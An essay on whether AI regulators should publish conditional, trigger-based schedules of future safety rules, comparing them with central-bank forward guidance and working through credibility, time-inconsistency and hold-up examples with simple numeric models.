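# Should AI regulators publish conditional paths of future rules?

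## What is a conditional path of future rules, and who proposes one for AI?

A conditional path of future rules is a published sequence of requirements that a regulator plans to impose, each taking effect on a stated date, under a stated condition, or both. Companies that build AI models could plan for these requirements years before they applied. Central banks have made comparable statements about interest rates, known as forward guidance, for more than two decades, and economists have studied when it works and when it goes wrong.

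An invented example shows the parts. Suppose that in January 2027 a national AI regulator publishes this table:

| Step | Condition | Requirement | Notice period | Backstop date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Three outside testing firms hold the regulator's licence | Developers must have one of these firms test each new top model before release | 3 months | 1 January 2028 |
| 2 | In the regulator's trials, novices using an AI model complete a set of laboratory tasks twice as often as novices with only a search engine | Developers must store the weights of such models (the numbers that make up a trained model) under security that would stop a well-funded criminal group | 6 months | 1 January 2029 |
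| 3 | Models complete, without help, half of the week-long research tasks that a developer's staff give them | Developers need approval before they use a stronger model for their own AI research | 1 month | 1 January 2031 |

The condition in each row is the trigger. Once the regulator announces that a trigger has been met, the notice period starts, and the requirement applies when it ends. If the trigger is never met, the requirement applies on the backstop date.

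Nobody has to do anything in January 2027, but the table is published so that developers start preparing early. A developer that expects its models to reach step 2 within two years, and needs more than six months to secure its data centres, already has a reason to start hiring.

### Forward guidance in central banking

A central bank manages a country's money, mainly by setting the policy rate, a short-term interest rate that other rates tend to follow. Forward guidance is what the bank tells the public about where short-term rates will probably go, according to Brookings' *What is forward guidance?* (2023). The US central bank, the Federal Reserve, began including such guidance in its statements in the early 2000s. Before it raised its rate in June 2004, it changed the wording of those statements step by step to signal that the rise was getting closer, according to the Federal Reserve's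 *What is forward guidance*.

A central bank's statements about future rates matter because most borrowing that affects the economy lasts for years. Suppose the policy rate is 4% this year and lenders expect 2% next year. A two-year loan will cost about 3% a year, because the lender could instead make two one-year loans in a row. If the central bank persuades lenders that the rate will stay at 4%, the two-year loan will cost about 4% a year. Some firms will then drop a planned investment, even though the central bank has not changed its rate. Central banks used the same mechanism to lower longer-term rates after the 2008 financial crisis. Policy rates were near zero and could hardly go lower, so central banks told the public that rates would stay low for longer than people would otherwise have expected.

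In practice, people use the term more loosely than this. Adrian (2026), in *Current Issues in Forward Guidance*, a note for the International Monetary Fund, finds it used for a commitment about future rates, for an economic forecast, and for an account of the bank's reaction function, which is how its decisions follow from the data it sees. An AI regulator could likewise promise the table above, forecast it, or publish no table and explain which test results worry it and how it would respond. The practice isn't settled among central banks either. The Federal Reserve dropped forward guidance from its statement in June 2026, as Daly (2026) reports in *Fed Scraps Forward Guidance Under Chair Kevin Warsh*.

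Future AI rules are like future interest rates in that people make long-lived decisions, such as building secure storage for model weights, based on what they expect an authority to do later. But a central bank sets its policy rate itself and can change that one number at its next meeting, whereas a safety requirement has many parts and a regulator may need a legislature's consent to impose it. A central bank can also see from bond prices within minutes whether lenders believe it, and an AI regulator has no comparable measure.

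### The choices in designing a path

Guidance can be calendar-based (tied to a date) or state-contingent (tied to an observable condition). With a date, the developer knows exactly when to be ready and nobody has to measure anything, but a rule written in 2027 for January 2029 depends on a guess about what models will be able to do by then. With a condition, the start date adjusts to the pace of the technology, but somebody has to test whether the condition has been met, and the developer can't be sure when the rule will start.

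The invented table uses both, and the backstop dates change the politics. Someone who doubts that AI will ever help a novice in a laboratory can accept step 2 if it depends only on its condition, because they expect that condition never to be met. If step 2 also has a backstop date, then in their view developers will have to buy expensive security in 2029 for nothing. But without a backstop, the requirement could fail to take effect for a bad reason, such as nobody having run the test.

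The regulator also has to make clear whether the table is a forecast or a promise. Economists call a forecast of the authority's own conduct Delphic guidance and a promise Odyssean guidance. Adrian places real statements on a continuum between the two. A forecast is easier to revise, but a promise gives developers more to rely on if they believe it. They have reason to doubt it because the policy that is best to announce is not always the best to carry out when the time comes, a problem economists call time inconsistency.

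Deciding how specific to be is harder for AI than for interest rates. *From Principles to Rules*, a July 2024 paper on regulating the most capable AI systems, contrasts specific rules with high-level principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level. It recommends that most requirements start out somewhat abstract, but allows that regulators can already write some as specific rules. Abstract requirements are awkward for a path because companies cannot budget for a standard as vague as "acceptable". But a detailed rule for 2031 may name a test that everyone has abandoned by 2029. A regulator could make the near steps specific and the distant ones general, then add detail as they approach. That would fit Adrian's advice to central banks to avoid unnecessary precision about their future actions when conditions are changing fast.

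A similar tension affects how far ahead the regulator should publish. The path has to cover at least the time it takes to build the slowest safeguard, or it comes too late to help. Each year beyond that adds steps that the regulator will probably have to rewrite, and developers who see distant steps rewritten may stop trusting the near ones.

### Delayed laws, consultations and pledges

A conditional path is similar to a law already in force with a delayed start, of which the EU AI Act is the best-known example in AI. In such a law, the legislature has settled the requirement and the date it takes effect, while a conditional path leaves open when a step will apply and, without a backstop, whether it will apply at all. The distinction is less clear when a legislature writes the conditions into a statute, because the path is then itself a law.

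Developers can learn little about later rules from a delayed start date, as a recent proposal for US legislation shows. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, proposes duties for developers that pass two fixed thresholds. The first is building models that take more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. The second is either earning over $500 million a year from AI or spending over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to start engaging an independent evaluator within six months of enactment, and a government agency would review the thresholds at least once a year. The framework's only statement about what comes later is that a threshold based on capabilities "may make sense" over time, so developers can tell that the scope could change but not what evidence would change it.

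In a consultation, a regulator asks for comments before it decides. Firms learn what subject it is working on and perhaps which way it leans, but the regulator has not yet said what it will do under any condition. A company writes its own voluntary pledge and can rewrite it. Customers and rivals may learn something from the pledge about that company's intentions, but not what the state will require of everyone.

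### The nearest proposals for AI

The best-developed idea related to a conditional path is the if-then commitment, which began as a kind of pledge. Under such a commitment, if an AI model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if the safeguards are not ready. Holden Karnofsky helped work out the idea in 2023 with the evaluation nonprofit METR, and described it in September 2024 in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a primer for the Carnegie Endowment. Others cite the primer as the source of the idea, though Karnofsky credits the term to an earlier paper.

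The primer works through one commitment in detail. Its trigger, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, is a model's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. He describes a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and suggests that a "substantial chance" might be anything above 10%. Once a model has this ability, the developer may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that can't meet both conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

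Nobody can test for that trigger directly, since the ideal experiment would have novices build real weapons. Karnofsky therefore describes a range of substitute tests. In the most expensive, volunteers attempt laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless organism. In the cheapest, the model answers biology questions, and if it does badly, the developer can argue that it could not stand in for an expert. The cheap tests are easier than the real task, so they can show that a model is far from the trigger but not that it has reached it. He proposes a buffer, so that the safeguards become due when tests suggest that the capability is near. Step 2 of the invented table would need a buffer too, because as written it could leave a dangerous model under weak security for the six-month notice period.

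Two of Karnofsky's arguments apply directly to a regulator's path. First, people who disagree about the future can agree on a condition. Those who expect the capability soon can expect safeguards soon, and those who think it will never arrive can assume that the commitment will require little more than some testing. A backstop date would undo this agreement. Second, a condition helps companies plan. A company that expects to reach the trigger in a given number of years can work backwards to the staff and security it will need by then. For example, he quotes Anthropic's statement that several of its teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of meeting its own next safety level in time.

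Karnofsky writes that regulators could enforce if-then commitments, and he does not expect voluntary ones to hold back companies racing for large commercial gains. In 2024 he still thought it was too early to prescribe specific commitments by law. He proposed that companies experiment first, followed by industry standards and outside audits, and that policymakers could start writing regulations after perhaps two years, or about autumn 2026. An article in the newsletter Transformer similarly argued that governments should force companies to write such commitments and keep them, but should not yet dictate the content. It also argued for legislating before any model crosses a trigger, because lawmakers who wait until then and need another 24 months to pass a law may be too late.

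Martin Skladany, a law professor at Penn State, wants legislation instead of if-then commitments. In the online Digest of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, he objects that such commitments do not cover every lab, carry no penalties and leave private companies to decide what is safe enough. *Adaptive AI Laws* proposes that legislators pass laws now that stay mostly dormant and change automatically as AI develops. Where the direction of change is unknown, the law would provide a different response for each outcome. Extra unemployment benefits would start if AI destroys jobs, and better sick leave would start if it creates them. For AI models themselves, which Skladany presumes will grow more powerful, he prefers triggers and sliding scales. A ban on training models on material about human psychological weaknesses, for example, could tighten gradually as models improve or start all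 at once when a model reaches a set benchmark.

Skladany's case for predictability comes closest to the logic of forward guidance, because labs would know in advance how the law will respond to what they do. He adds that many AI engineers blame the lack of regulation for their neglect of safeguards, because they fear falling behind less careful labs. A rule that binds every lab at the same condition would ease that fear. But he also counts it as a strength that legislators could always change these laws, and he doesn't reconcile this with predictability. A lab that expects the legislature to rewrite step 3 gains little from reading it. The proposal also rarely says which benchmark would count or who would run the test.

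O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), two lawyers who place themselves on opposite sides of the argument over how much to regulate AI, offer a more precise draft in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*. They would have some rules start only when AI can do most of the work of complying with them. Their sample clause belongs to an imaginary bill on exporting the weights of models that make it much easier to engineer a pathogen. The bill would take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated system could tell which models the bill covers, with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1% each and a price of at most $10,000 per check. The clause has a condition, an official who declares it met and a notice period, and lacks only a backstop date. That matters because the condition depends on the cost of compliance, not on the danger. O'Keefe and Frazier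 concede that the rule could arrive too late if dangerous models come before cheap compliance tools.

They also claim that such a clause would encourage developers to build compliance tools by signaling that there will be a market for them. This is plausible for a firm that wants to sell the tools. But a developer that would rather never face the rule has an incentive not to build them, because the rule cannot start until somebody builds one.

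A larger group backs a looser version. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) called for a "blueprint" that would match conditions, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, to candidate policy responses. Researchers and policy specialists would draw it up together, and it would be non-binding. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* applies the same format to the labour market, with separate packages of government measures for unemployment of about 5%, about 10% and unprecedented levels. The packages would mainly support workers, and they contain no safety rules for developers.

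Little has been published on the analogy with central banking, and no author seems to have applied forward guidance to AI regulation by name. Skladany borrows the decision tree from machine learning, Karnofsky builds on company policies, and O'Keefe and Frazier start from the cost of compliance. They therefore write much more about what the conditions might be than about whether developers would believe them.

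These proposals also leave open the main empirical question, which is whether a published path changes how much developers invest in safety, and in which direction. Their closest thing to evidence is Anthropic's remark about hiring, which concerns a pledge the company wrote for itself. A path could lead developers to spend on safeguards earlier, as Karnofsky hopes. It could also lead them to release a model early, before a trigger is met, or to put off all such spending until the notice period begins.

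## Why might developers disbelieve a promise of future rules?

A published path makes developers spend early only if they expect the regulator to follow it. Developers have reason to doubt this even when the regulator sincerely intends to do so. By the time a requirement takes effect, developers have already prepared or failed to prepare, so the announcement can no longer influence that choice, and the regulator may now prefer to do something else.

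This is the problem of time inconsistency, and the standard account of it is Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). One of their examples is a flood plain where the government would rather nobody built houses. If people build there anyway, the government's best remaining option is to protect the houses with expensive dams and levees. The government can announce that it will never pay for flood protection, and people who believed this would not live on the plain. But people who think ahead know that the government will prefer levees to flooded houses once the houses are there. So they build, and the army's engineers then build the levees. In this example, only a law against building on the plain prevents that outcome. The background paper for Kydland and Prescott's Nobel Prize (2004) says that many policy decisions have the same problem, including those on tax rates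 and monetary policy.

Kydland and Prescott write that policymakers need not be "stupid or evil" for this to happen, and they don't blame short-sightedness either. A government that makes the best choice at each moment may weigh the whole future correctly, but it leaves out how people's expectation of that choice affected their earlier behaviour.

They show this with two periods. What people do in period 1 depends partly on the policy they expect in period 2. A government that waits until period 2 to decide takes what people did in period 1 as given. A government that could fix the whole plan at the start would also count how its period 2 policy changes what people do in period 1. The value of this effect is the size of the change multiplied by how much each unit of change is worth to society. If either is zero, the government does equally well by waiting. Otherwise, the best plan differs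 from what the government will want to do later.

The problem remains when the promise has conditions. Kydland and Prescott note that a policy can be a set of responses to whatever the government observes, and their argument still holds. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion*, an explainer from a regional branch of the US central bank, calls a rule "activist" if it sets different responses to different circumstances. The invented table of AI requirements is an activist rule. When models reach the trigger in step 2, the regulator still has to decide whether to go through with the requirement.

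### A worked example

Suppose a developer can spend 4 units of money on safety engineering for a product now, but can't do it later because the engineering takes too long. Some years later, a regulator chooses whether to enforce a requirement it announced at the start. If the developer did the engineering, it meets the requirement and its product does no harm.

If the developer has not done the engineering and the regulator enforces the requirement, the developer must withdraw the product. It loses 12 and its customers lose 3, so society loses 15. If the regulator waives the requirement, the product stays on sale and does harm worth 10 to other people.

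| Developer now | Regulator later | Developer loses | Society loses in all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spends 4 | Enforces or waives | 4 | 4 |
| Spends nothing | Enforces | 12 | 15 |
| Spends nothing | Waives | 0 | 10 |

If a developer is unprepared, enforcing the rule would mean a loss of 15 and waiving it a loss of 10, so the regulator waives it. The developer foresees this and spends nothing, because preparing would cost it 4 and it loses nothing by being unprepared. The harm of 10 then occurs. If the developer had believed the promise, it would have spent 4 to avoid losing 12, and society would have lost only the 4. A believed promise is therefore worth 10 − 4 = 6 to society, and the regulator never has to withdraw anything.

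The promise's credibility is the probability p that the developer assigns to enforcement. Doing nothing costs the developer 12p on average, and the engineering costs 4. The developer therefore invests when 12p is greater than 4, which means p must exceed one third. The threshold is this low because losing the product would cost three times as much as the engineering.

Suppose the regulator also loses something by breaking its word, such as trust or a lawsuit, and call that loss R. Its total loss is then 10 + R if it waives the rule and 15 if it enforces it, so it enforces only if R is greater than 5. A developer that knew R exactly would be sure of the outcome. Its p is between 0 and 1 because it doesn't know R or doesn't know who will be in charge.

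The 5 is the cost of withdrawing the product minus the harm of leaving it on sale, so the problem is much larger for some requirements than for others. If the harm were 20, the regulator would enforce the rule even if it didn't care about its reputation. Promises to stop catastrophic harm should therefore be easier to believe than promises to stop moderate harm, as long as the officials in charge at the time still think the catastrophe is likely enough to justify enforcement. A requirement that applies before release is also easier to enforce than one that removes a product hospitals and banks already depend on.

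A firm may stay unprepared on purpose. *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems* (Gersbach and Glazer) models environmental rules and shows that a firm can refuse to invest in cleaner production, "forcing the regulator to void the proposed regulation". *Self-Financing Environmental Mechanisms* (Breitscheidel and Gersbach, 2005) cites the US Clean Air Act as a real case. The government repeatedly delayed the standards in the 1970 act. In 1977, after industry claimed the standards would shut down factories, Congress weakened and postponed them.

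This history fits the theory but does not prove it, because Congress would have done the same if the firms had tried hard and failed, and the two cases look alike from outside. An AI regulator would have the same trouble. A developer that says it could not secure its model weights in time may be telling the truth, and the regulator's best choice at that point is the same either way.

### What a reputation is worth

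In the example, the regulator chooses only once. A real regulator expects to make more promises and might keep this one so that developers believe the next. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, worked out the extent to which this motive would lead a central bank to keep its promises.

Their central bank dislikes inflation but gains when inflation turns out higher than people expected, because the surprise can raise employment and reduce the real value of government debt. Its cost in each period is

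(a/2)i² − b(i − e),

where i is inflation, e is the inflation that people expected, and a and b measure how much inflation hurts and how much a surprise helps. Taking e as given, the bank does best by setting i = b/a. With a = 1 and b = 6, that is 6% inflation. But people can do the same sum. They expect 6%, nobody is surprised, and the bank bears a cost of 18 for nothing. If it could bind itself to zero inflation, its cost would be zero.

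Suppose the bank promises zero inflation and people believe it. The bank can gain 18 by breaking the promise. In the model, people respond by expecting 6% inflation in the next period and then trusting the bank again, so the bank also loses 18, but one period later. The bank values a loss in the next period at q times the same loss today, where q is less than 1. The punishment is therefore always smaller than the gain, and nobody should believe a promise of zero inflation.

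People can believe a milder promise. The lowest inflation rate that the bank's reputation can support is (b/a)(1 − q)/(1 + q), which is 2% if q is 0.5 and about 0.7% if q is 0.8. A patient bank can make a nearly ideal promise, while a bank that cares little about the future can promise hardly anything. Similarly, an AI regulator should announce requirements that it would not find too painful to enforce. If society lost 12 instead of 15 from withdrawing the product, the regulator would need a reputation worth only 2 to keep its word.

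The same reasoning gives a rough test for the regulator in the worked example. Suppose it will face the same situation at every later step, and developers who see it waive one requirement will disbelieve the next. If it waives a requirement, society loses the 6 that the next promise would have gained. The regulator therefore enforces if 6q is greater than 5, that is, if q exceeds 5/6. If developers never believed it again, the total loss would be 6q/(1 − q), and q would only have to exceed 5/11, or about 0.45.

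Officials are probably not this patient. An official with an even chance of leaving office before the next step, and no interest in what happens afterwards, has a q of at most 0.5. That is far too low if disbelief lasts for one step and barely enough if it lasts forever. It is also unclear how long disbelief would last. Barro and Gordon found that different lengths of punishment each produce a different stable outcome, and they had no satisfactory way to predict which one people would settle on. A new agency head could also reasonably ask for a fresh start.

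An AI regulator has two further handicaps. First, developers get few chances to learn whether it keeps its promises. A central bank decides on interest rates several times a year, so people soon learn whether it keeps its word, but the invented table would give developers only three chances in about four years, each about a different requirement. Second, the table has a last step, and Barro and Gordon note that their mechanism cannot work if everyone knows when the game will end. At step 3 the regulator has no later promise to protect, so it would waive the requirement. Developers who foresee this have no reason to treat step 2 as a test of step 3, so the regulator has no reason to keep its promise at step 2 either, and the same then applies to step 1. A regulator that expects to go on making rules after 2031 largely avoids this problem, since nobody knows which promise will be its last.

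In Barro and Gordon's model, when conditions vary, the central bank sometimes accepts a painful policy in quiet times, when keeping its word does little harm, so that it has credibility to use in an emergency. An AI regulator could likewise enforce step 1 strictly, even against a popular product, because a developer can fix a missed outside test fairly quickly. But developers may not learn much from that about whether the regulator would enforce a step that closed down a product for a year. Barro and Gordon also expect promises to fail in wartime, when the government cares less about later years and gains more from a surprise. A government that thinks it is in a race for AI might behave similarly.

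### Changing the terms after firms have invested

A developer that does prepare faces a different danger. The regulator can change the terms after the developer has spent money it cannot recover and so has lost much of its power to object. Economists call this a hold-up problem. In the original version, as Breitscheidel and Gersbach describe it, a firm decides not to build something for a single buyer because it expects that, once the thing is built, the buyer will offer to pay only the running costs.

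Governments have this temptation too. Kydland and Prescott point out that once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone use it and give the inventor no patent. Barro and Gordon compare surprise inflation to an unexpected tax on existing capital, which raises money without discouraging investment that has already happened. In both cases, people who expect the policy will invent or invest less in the first place.

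For AI, the corresponding temptation is to tighten the rules. Suppose the developer has spent 4 on safety engineering, and the regulator now considers a further requirement that costs 9 and prevents further harm worth 10. The regulator gains by adding it, and the developer will comply because it would lose 12 by leaving the market. But a developer that foresaw both requirements would have to spend 13 to keep a product worth 12. It would not do the safety engineering, and society would lose the benefit of the first requirement as well.

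Climate economists also use the term hold-up, but mostly for a government that loosens its policy. *Time inconsistent environmental policy and optimal delegation* (Mash, Helm and Hepburn, 2003) describes a government that sets a high carbon tax so that firms invest in low-carbon technology. Once they have invested, the government can cut the tax to lower energy prices, redistribute income or win an election. The investment is profitable only at the higher tax, so firms that expect the cut do not invest. *Credible carbon policy* (Helm, Hepburn and Mash, 2003) traces the problem to three conditions: the government has several objectives, energy investments are irreversible, and nothing stops the government from breaking its promise.

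All three conditions hold for AI. Governments want safe AI but also growth and national strength, a developer can't resell years of safety engineering, and a regulator can usually amend its own plans. So a careful developer can lose by preparing. If it spends 4 while its rival spends nothing, and the regulator then waives the requirement, the spending has only put it at a disadvantage. This would be worse than if developers generally failed to prepare, because those most inclined to believe a regulator would learn that they were wrong to.

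Brunner, Flachsland and Marschinski (2012), in *Credible commitment in carbon policy*, add that uncertainty about future rules has sources besides this kind of manoeuvring. Governments learn more about climate damage and the cost of cutting emissions, and political majorities change. Learning matters at least as much in AI, where a regulator may discover in 2029 that the safeguard it chose in 2027 does not work. It should then tighten the rule. A developer would struggle to tell this from opportunism, because the regulator would cite new evidence in both cases. Brunner and colleagues accept that commitment encourages investment, but they count the lost freedom to respond to new information as a real drawback.

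### Which temptation is likelier for AI?

Most requirements seem more likely to be waived or postponed than opportunistically tightened. This is a judgement based on the structure of the industry, not a measured result, although the EU's postponement of some of its AI rules is consistent with it.

One reason is that a few large companies develop the most capable models. A developer with a large share of the market knows that if it doesn't prepare for a rule, the regulator will be less willing to impose it. In an industry with a thousand small firms, no firm has this influence, because the regulator can close any one of them with little harm to anyone else.

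Competition between developers weakens this argument. Suppose two developers are like the one in the example, but only one has done the engineering. If the regulator removes the unprepared developer's product, that developer loses 12, but its rival gains business worth 5 and the customers who switch lose only 1. Society's loss is 12 − 5 + 1 = 8, which is less than the harm of 10, so the regulator enforces. Each developer knows that it would lose 12 if it were the only one unprepared, and would gain 5 for an outlay of 4 if it were the only one prepared. Both therefore invest, and the regulator's promise becomes believable even if the regulator has no reputation to rely on.

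Breitscheidel and Gersbach want to create this situation deliberately by taxing the firm that did not invest and paying the money to the firm that did. For AI, a lot depends on whether the prepared developer has enough computing capacity to take on its rival's customers. If both developers stay unprepared, customers have no prepared developer to switch to, and the regulator faces the same problem as in the original example.

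Competition between countries makes officials more tempted to waive a rule. Officials who fear that another country will overtake their own will count that risk as part of the loss from withdrawing a product. If they add 5 for it, the loss from enforcing is 20 instead of 15, and they will enforce only if the loss from breaking their word exceeds 10. The same fear makes them less likely to tighten rules unexpectedly, because they want their country's developers to stay ahead.

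A change of government can push policy either way. Kydland and Prescott observe that a new administration with different aims changes expectations before it has done anything. A path that runs from 2027 to 2031 will cross at least one election in most democracies, and the winner may feel no duty to keep its predecessor's promises. The path can still work. If the developer thinks the present government would certainly enforce the rules and a new one would certainly waive them, and gives each an even chance of being in office, p is one half, which is still above one third.

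Tightening has to be severe before it deters a developer from complying. In the example, a developer that is sure of enforcement will pay the first 4 as long as it expects later additions to cost less than 8, because the product is worth 12. A more profitable product would leave room for larger additions. A developer that expects stricter rules may even build to the stricter standard from the start, since that is often cheaper than rebuilding, but the prospect of a waiver gives it no such incentive.

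Regulators are most likely to tighten rules suddenly after a serious accident, when voters would want action and few would object that developers had relied on a milder plan. Fear of tighter rules may also do harm by making developers secretive. Breitscheidel and Gersbach cite a study of a "cartel of silence" among engineers that kept a government from imposing stricter environmental rules. If a regulator raises its demands whenever a safeguard proves workable, AI developers have a reason to keep quiet about what works.

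### Would developers invest anyway?

The worked example assumes that the developer can do the engineering only at the start, which is not true of every AI requirement. If the work can be done later in a few months, an unprepared developer has to suspend its product for that time instead of losing it. Society might then lose 5 from enforcement instead of 15, and the regulator would enforce because this is less than the harm of 10. The argument therefore applies mainly to safeguards that take a long time to build, such as highly secure data centres. Early notice is also most useful for these safeguards.

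The regulator in the example also has no penalty except withdrawal. Suppose it could fine the developer 5 for missing the requirement. A fine moves money to the treasury without destroying anything, so the regulator has no reason to waive it, and a developer that is certain to pay 5 would rather spend 4. Breitscheidel and Gersbach assume that a government cannot directly punish a firm for failing to invest, because a court often can't verify whether it did, and they give research and development as a clear case. Much safety engineering is research. A regulator can more easily fine a developer for failing an outside test. But a fine leaves the product on sale, which isn't good enough if the harm could be catastrophic.

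A government could also pay for the engineering. The working paper *Climate Policy without Commitment* (2010) finds that the time inconsistency problem disappears if the government can subsidise current research into clean technology at the optimal level. In the example, a subsidy of slightly more than 4 for finished engineering would make the developer invest regardless of what it believed about later rules. But optimal subsidies are a strong requirement, because officials would have to know which safety research deserves the money. Taxpayers would also be paying companies that can often afford the work themselves.

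The most important assumption is that compliance is all the developer gains from safety engineering. Suppose that the engineering also brings it a private benefit of v, through customers who want a reliable product, fewer lawsuits or staff who would otherwise leave. The developer then invests if p exceeds (4 − v)/12. With v at 2, any chance of enforcement above one in six is enough. With v above 4, the developer invests even if it is sure that the regulator will waive, so the regulator's promise is harmless but achieves nothing. In Kydland and Prescott's two-period argument, the problem also disappears when later policy has no effect on earlier behaviour.

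The three steps in the invented table differ widely in this respect. Secure storage for model weights protects the developer's most valuable property, so v is substantial, although a developer guarding against commercial theft may buy less security than the public needs. Outside testing before release can win over cautious customers, but it takes time and may produce embarrassing results. Step 3, under which a developer needs approval before it uses a stronger model for its own AI research, slows the developer down and gives it nothing to sell. Its v is probably negative, so the developer needs more confidence in enforcement before it prepares. But step 3 is also the rule that officials worried about foreign rivals would be most tempted to waive.

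## What is the difference between forecasting a rule and promising one?

In January 2012 the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee announced that the economy would probably warrant exceptionally low interest rates "at least through late 2014". The statement could be read as a forecast of a weak economy, in which the committee would keep rates low as it usually did. It could also be read as a promise to keep rates low until late 2014 even if the economy recovered sooner.

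Campbell, Evans and colleagues (2012), in *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance*, introduced the terms Delphic, for guidance that forecasts policy, and Odyssean, for guidance that promises it. The oracle at Delphi foretold events, while Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew the Sirens' song would make him want to leave the ship. One of the four economists, Charles Evans, attended meetings of the Fed's rate-setting committee as head of the Chicago Fed, but they set out to use only public information in their analysis.

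### The policy-rate equation

In the slides for their talk, *Macroeconomic Effects of FOMC Forward Guidance*, Campbell and colleagues put the distinction in one line:

policy rate = g(economic conditions) + deviations from the rule

Here g is the central bank's reaction function, which describes how it normally responds to conditions such as inflation and unemployment. A bank gives Delphic guidance when it forecasts economic conditions and its normal response to them, and Odyssean guidance when it commits to deviating from that response in the future.

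Suppose a central bank normally sets its interest rate at 4% when unemployment is 5%, and lowers it by one point for each extra point of unemployment. It expects unemployment of 7% in two years, so it forecasts a rate of 2%. If unemployment turns out to be 5%, the bank sets its rate at 4%. Its forecast was wrong, but it has broken no promise. If it had promised a rate of 2% whatever happened, it would have to set the rate two points lower than it normally would. The promise changes the bank's decision only if unemployment turns out to be something other than 7%.

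Time inconsistency is therefore a problem only for the deviations. A bank has no reason to abandon g later, because g describes what it would want to do anyway.

A central bank can also announce a deviation from its rule without committing to it. Campbell and colleagues estimated the deviations that the public expected from the Federal Reserve, and noted that these could arise with or without a credible commitment. Their data could show that people expected a deviation, but not that the Fed had committed to one.

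### Why a bank at zero needs a promise

If a central bank can still cut its rate, it can respond to a slump directly. Eggertsson and Woodford (2003), in *The Zero Bound on Interest Rates and Optimal Monetary Policy*, asked what it should do once the rate is at zero. In their model, people decide how much to spend by looking at interest rates far into the future. Written out over all future quarters, their spending equation is

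x = −σ × the sum of (i − π − n),

where x is the gap between actual output and its normal level, i is the policy rate people expect in each quarter, π is expected inflation, and n is the natural rate, meaning the inflation-adjusted interest rate that would keep output at its normal level. The number σ measures how strongly spending responds to interest rates, and they set it at 0.5. Suppose the natural rate will eventually return to 4% a year, or 1% a quarter. Each quarter after that in which people expect the bank to hold its rate at zero then adds about 0.5% to output in every earlier quarter, before any effect on inflation.

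In their main example, a shock pushes the natural rate down to −2%, and each quarter it has a one in ten chance of returning to 4%. A central bank that aims for zero inflation whenever it can will raise its interest rate as soon as the natural rate recovers. People foresee this, and during the slump output is 14% below normal and prices fall by 10% a year. Under the best policy, if the slump lasts 15 quarters, the bank holds its rate at zero for five more quarters and accepts a small boom and slight inflation. Because people expect the boom, they spend more during the slump, which prevents most of the damage.

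A forecast cannot do this, because the bank would rather raise its rate once the slump is over, and an honest forecast would have to include that increase. The bank has to convince people that it will keep its rate low because of a slump that has already ended.

The right delay isn't always five quarters. In *Policy Options in a Liquidity Trap*, a short companion paper, Eggertsson and Woodford conclude that the promise should be conditional, so even the classic argument for Odyssean guidance supports a trigger rather than a date. The bank would announce a target for the price level and keep its rate at zero until prices reached it, without saying when that would be.

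### Does AI regulation have a similar case?

An AI regulator is in a similar position when it wants developers to be more careful now but cannot yet require it. It may lack a technical standard to enforce, qualified firms to do the testing, or authority from the legislature.

A regulator that can't act yet doesn't always need to make a promise. Suppose it lacks testing firms today but will certainly want outside tests once the firms exist. It can forecast that it will require those tests. Developers who believe the forecast will prepare, and the regulator will later do what it prefers. But if it would rather waive the rule for unprepared developers, as in the earlier worked example, an honest forecast would have to include that waiver, so the regulator needs a promise to get developers to prepare.

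The closest match to Eggertsson and Woodford's case is a regulator that wants to influence releases before its powers begin. It could promise that, once it has those powers, it will test every model released in the meantime and withdraw those that fail. By then, the regulator will be tempted to leave popular models on sale. Like the central bank that keeps its rate low after a slump, it would have to accept a worse outcome later to change behaviour earlier.

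The comparison with central banks is weaker when a regulator lacks the legal power to make the rule. Eggertsson and Woodford point out that a central bank can clearly control its future policy rate if it has the will, so people need only judge whether it does. Developers must also judge whether a regulator without the power will ever get it, which only the legislature can decide. A regulator that has the power and is waiting for a standard is much more like a central bank.

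A new regulator also has no way to build credibility before it makes a promise. Eggertsson and Woodford recommend that a central bank follow its price-level target in normal times, so that people have seen it keep to the target before interest rates reach zero. An AI regulator may have to make its most demanding promise before it has enforced anything.

### Four sentences from an AI regulator

The equation for an AI regulator would be

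requirement = h(conditions) + promised departures

where h is the regulator's own reaction function. The conditions would include test results, the number of qualified testers, the cost of compliance and probably what other countries are doing. A requirement usually has many parts, so the equation works best for something countable, such as the weeks of outside testing before a release.

A regulator can promise to be stricter or more lenient than it may later prefer. It might promise to withdraw models that it would later rather leave on sale. Or it might promise that until 2031 it will require no more than four weeks of testing, even if it later wants eight. That would protect developers who fear that the regulator will tighten the rules after they have invested.

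Here are four ways in which the regulator could announce outside audits of the most capable models:

| Sentence | Type | If AI improves more slowly than expected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "We expect to require audits by 2029." | Delphic, with a date | Audits probably start later, and no promise is broken |
| "We would require audits if models could guide a novice through dangerous laboratory work." | Delphic, with a condition | The regulator probably waits |
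| "Audits apply from 1 January 2029, whatever the tests show." | Odyssean, with a date | Audits start anyway |
| "Audits apply once condition X is met." | Odyssean, with a condition, if something binds the regulator | Audits start later, as announced |

A regulator can forecast that it would require audits under a certain condition, or promise to require them under the same condition, and developers might see no difference for years. But suppose the condition is met when only one testing firm exists, so that audits would delay every release by a year. A regulator that only forecast the audits could decide to wait because of the delay, while one that promised them would have to impose them or break its word.

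The verb alone is weak evidence of a promise, since an official can write "audits apply" in a press release that binds nobody. A developer learns more from asking who could force the regulator to act, or what the regulator would lose by not acting. The choice of X matters too. If X describes exactly the circumstances in which the regulator would want audits anyway, the regulator has promised no departure from h. The sentence is still useful because developers can learn h from it.

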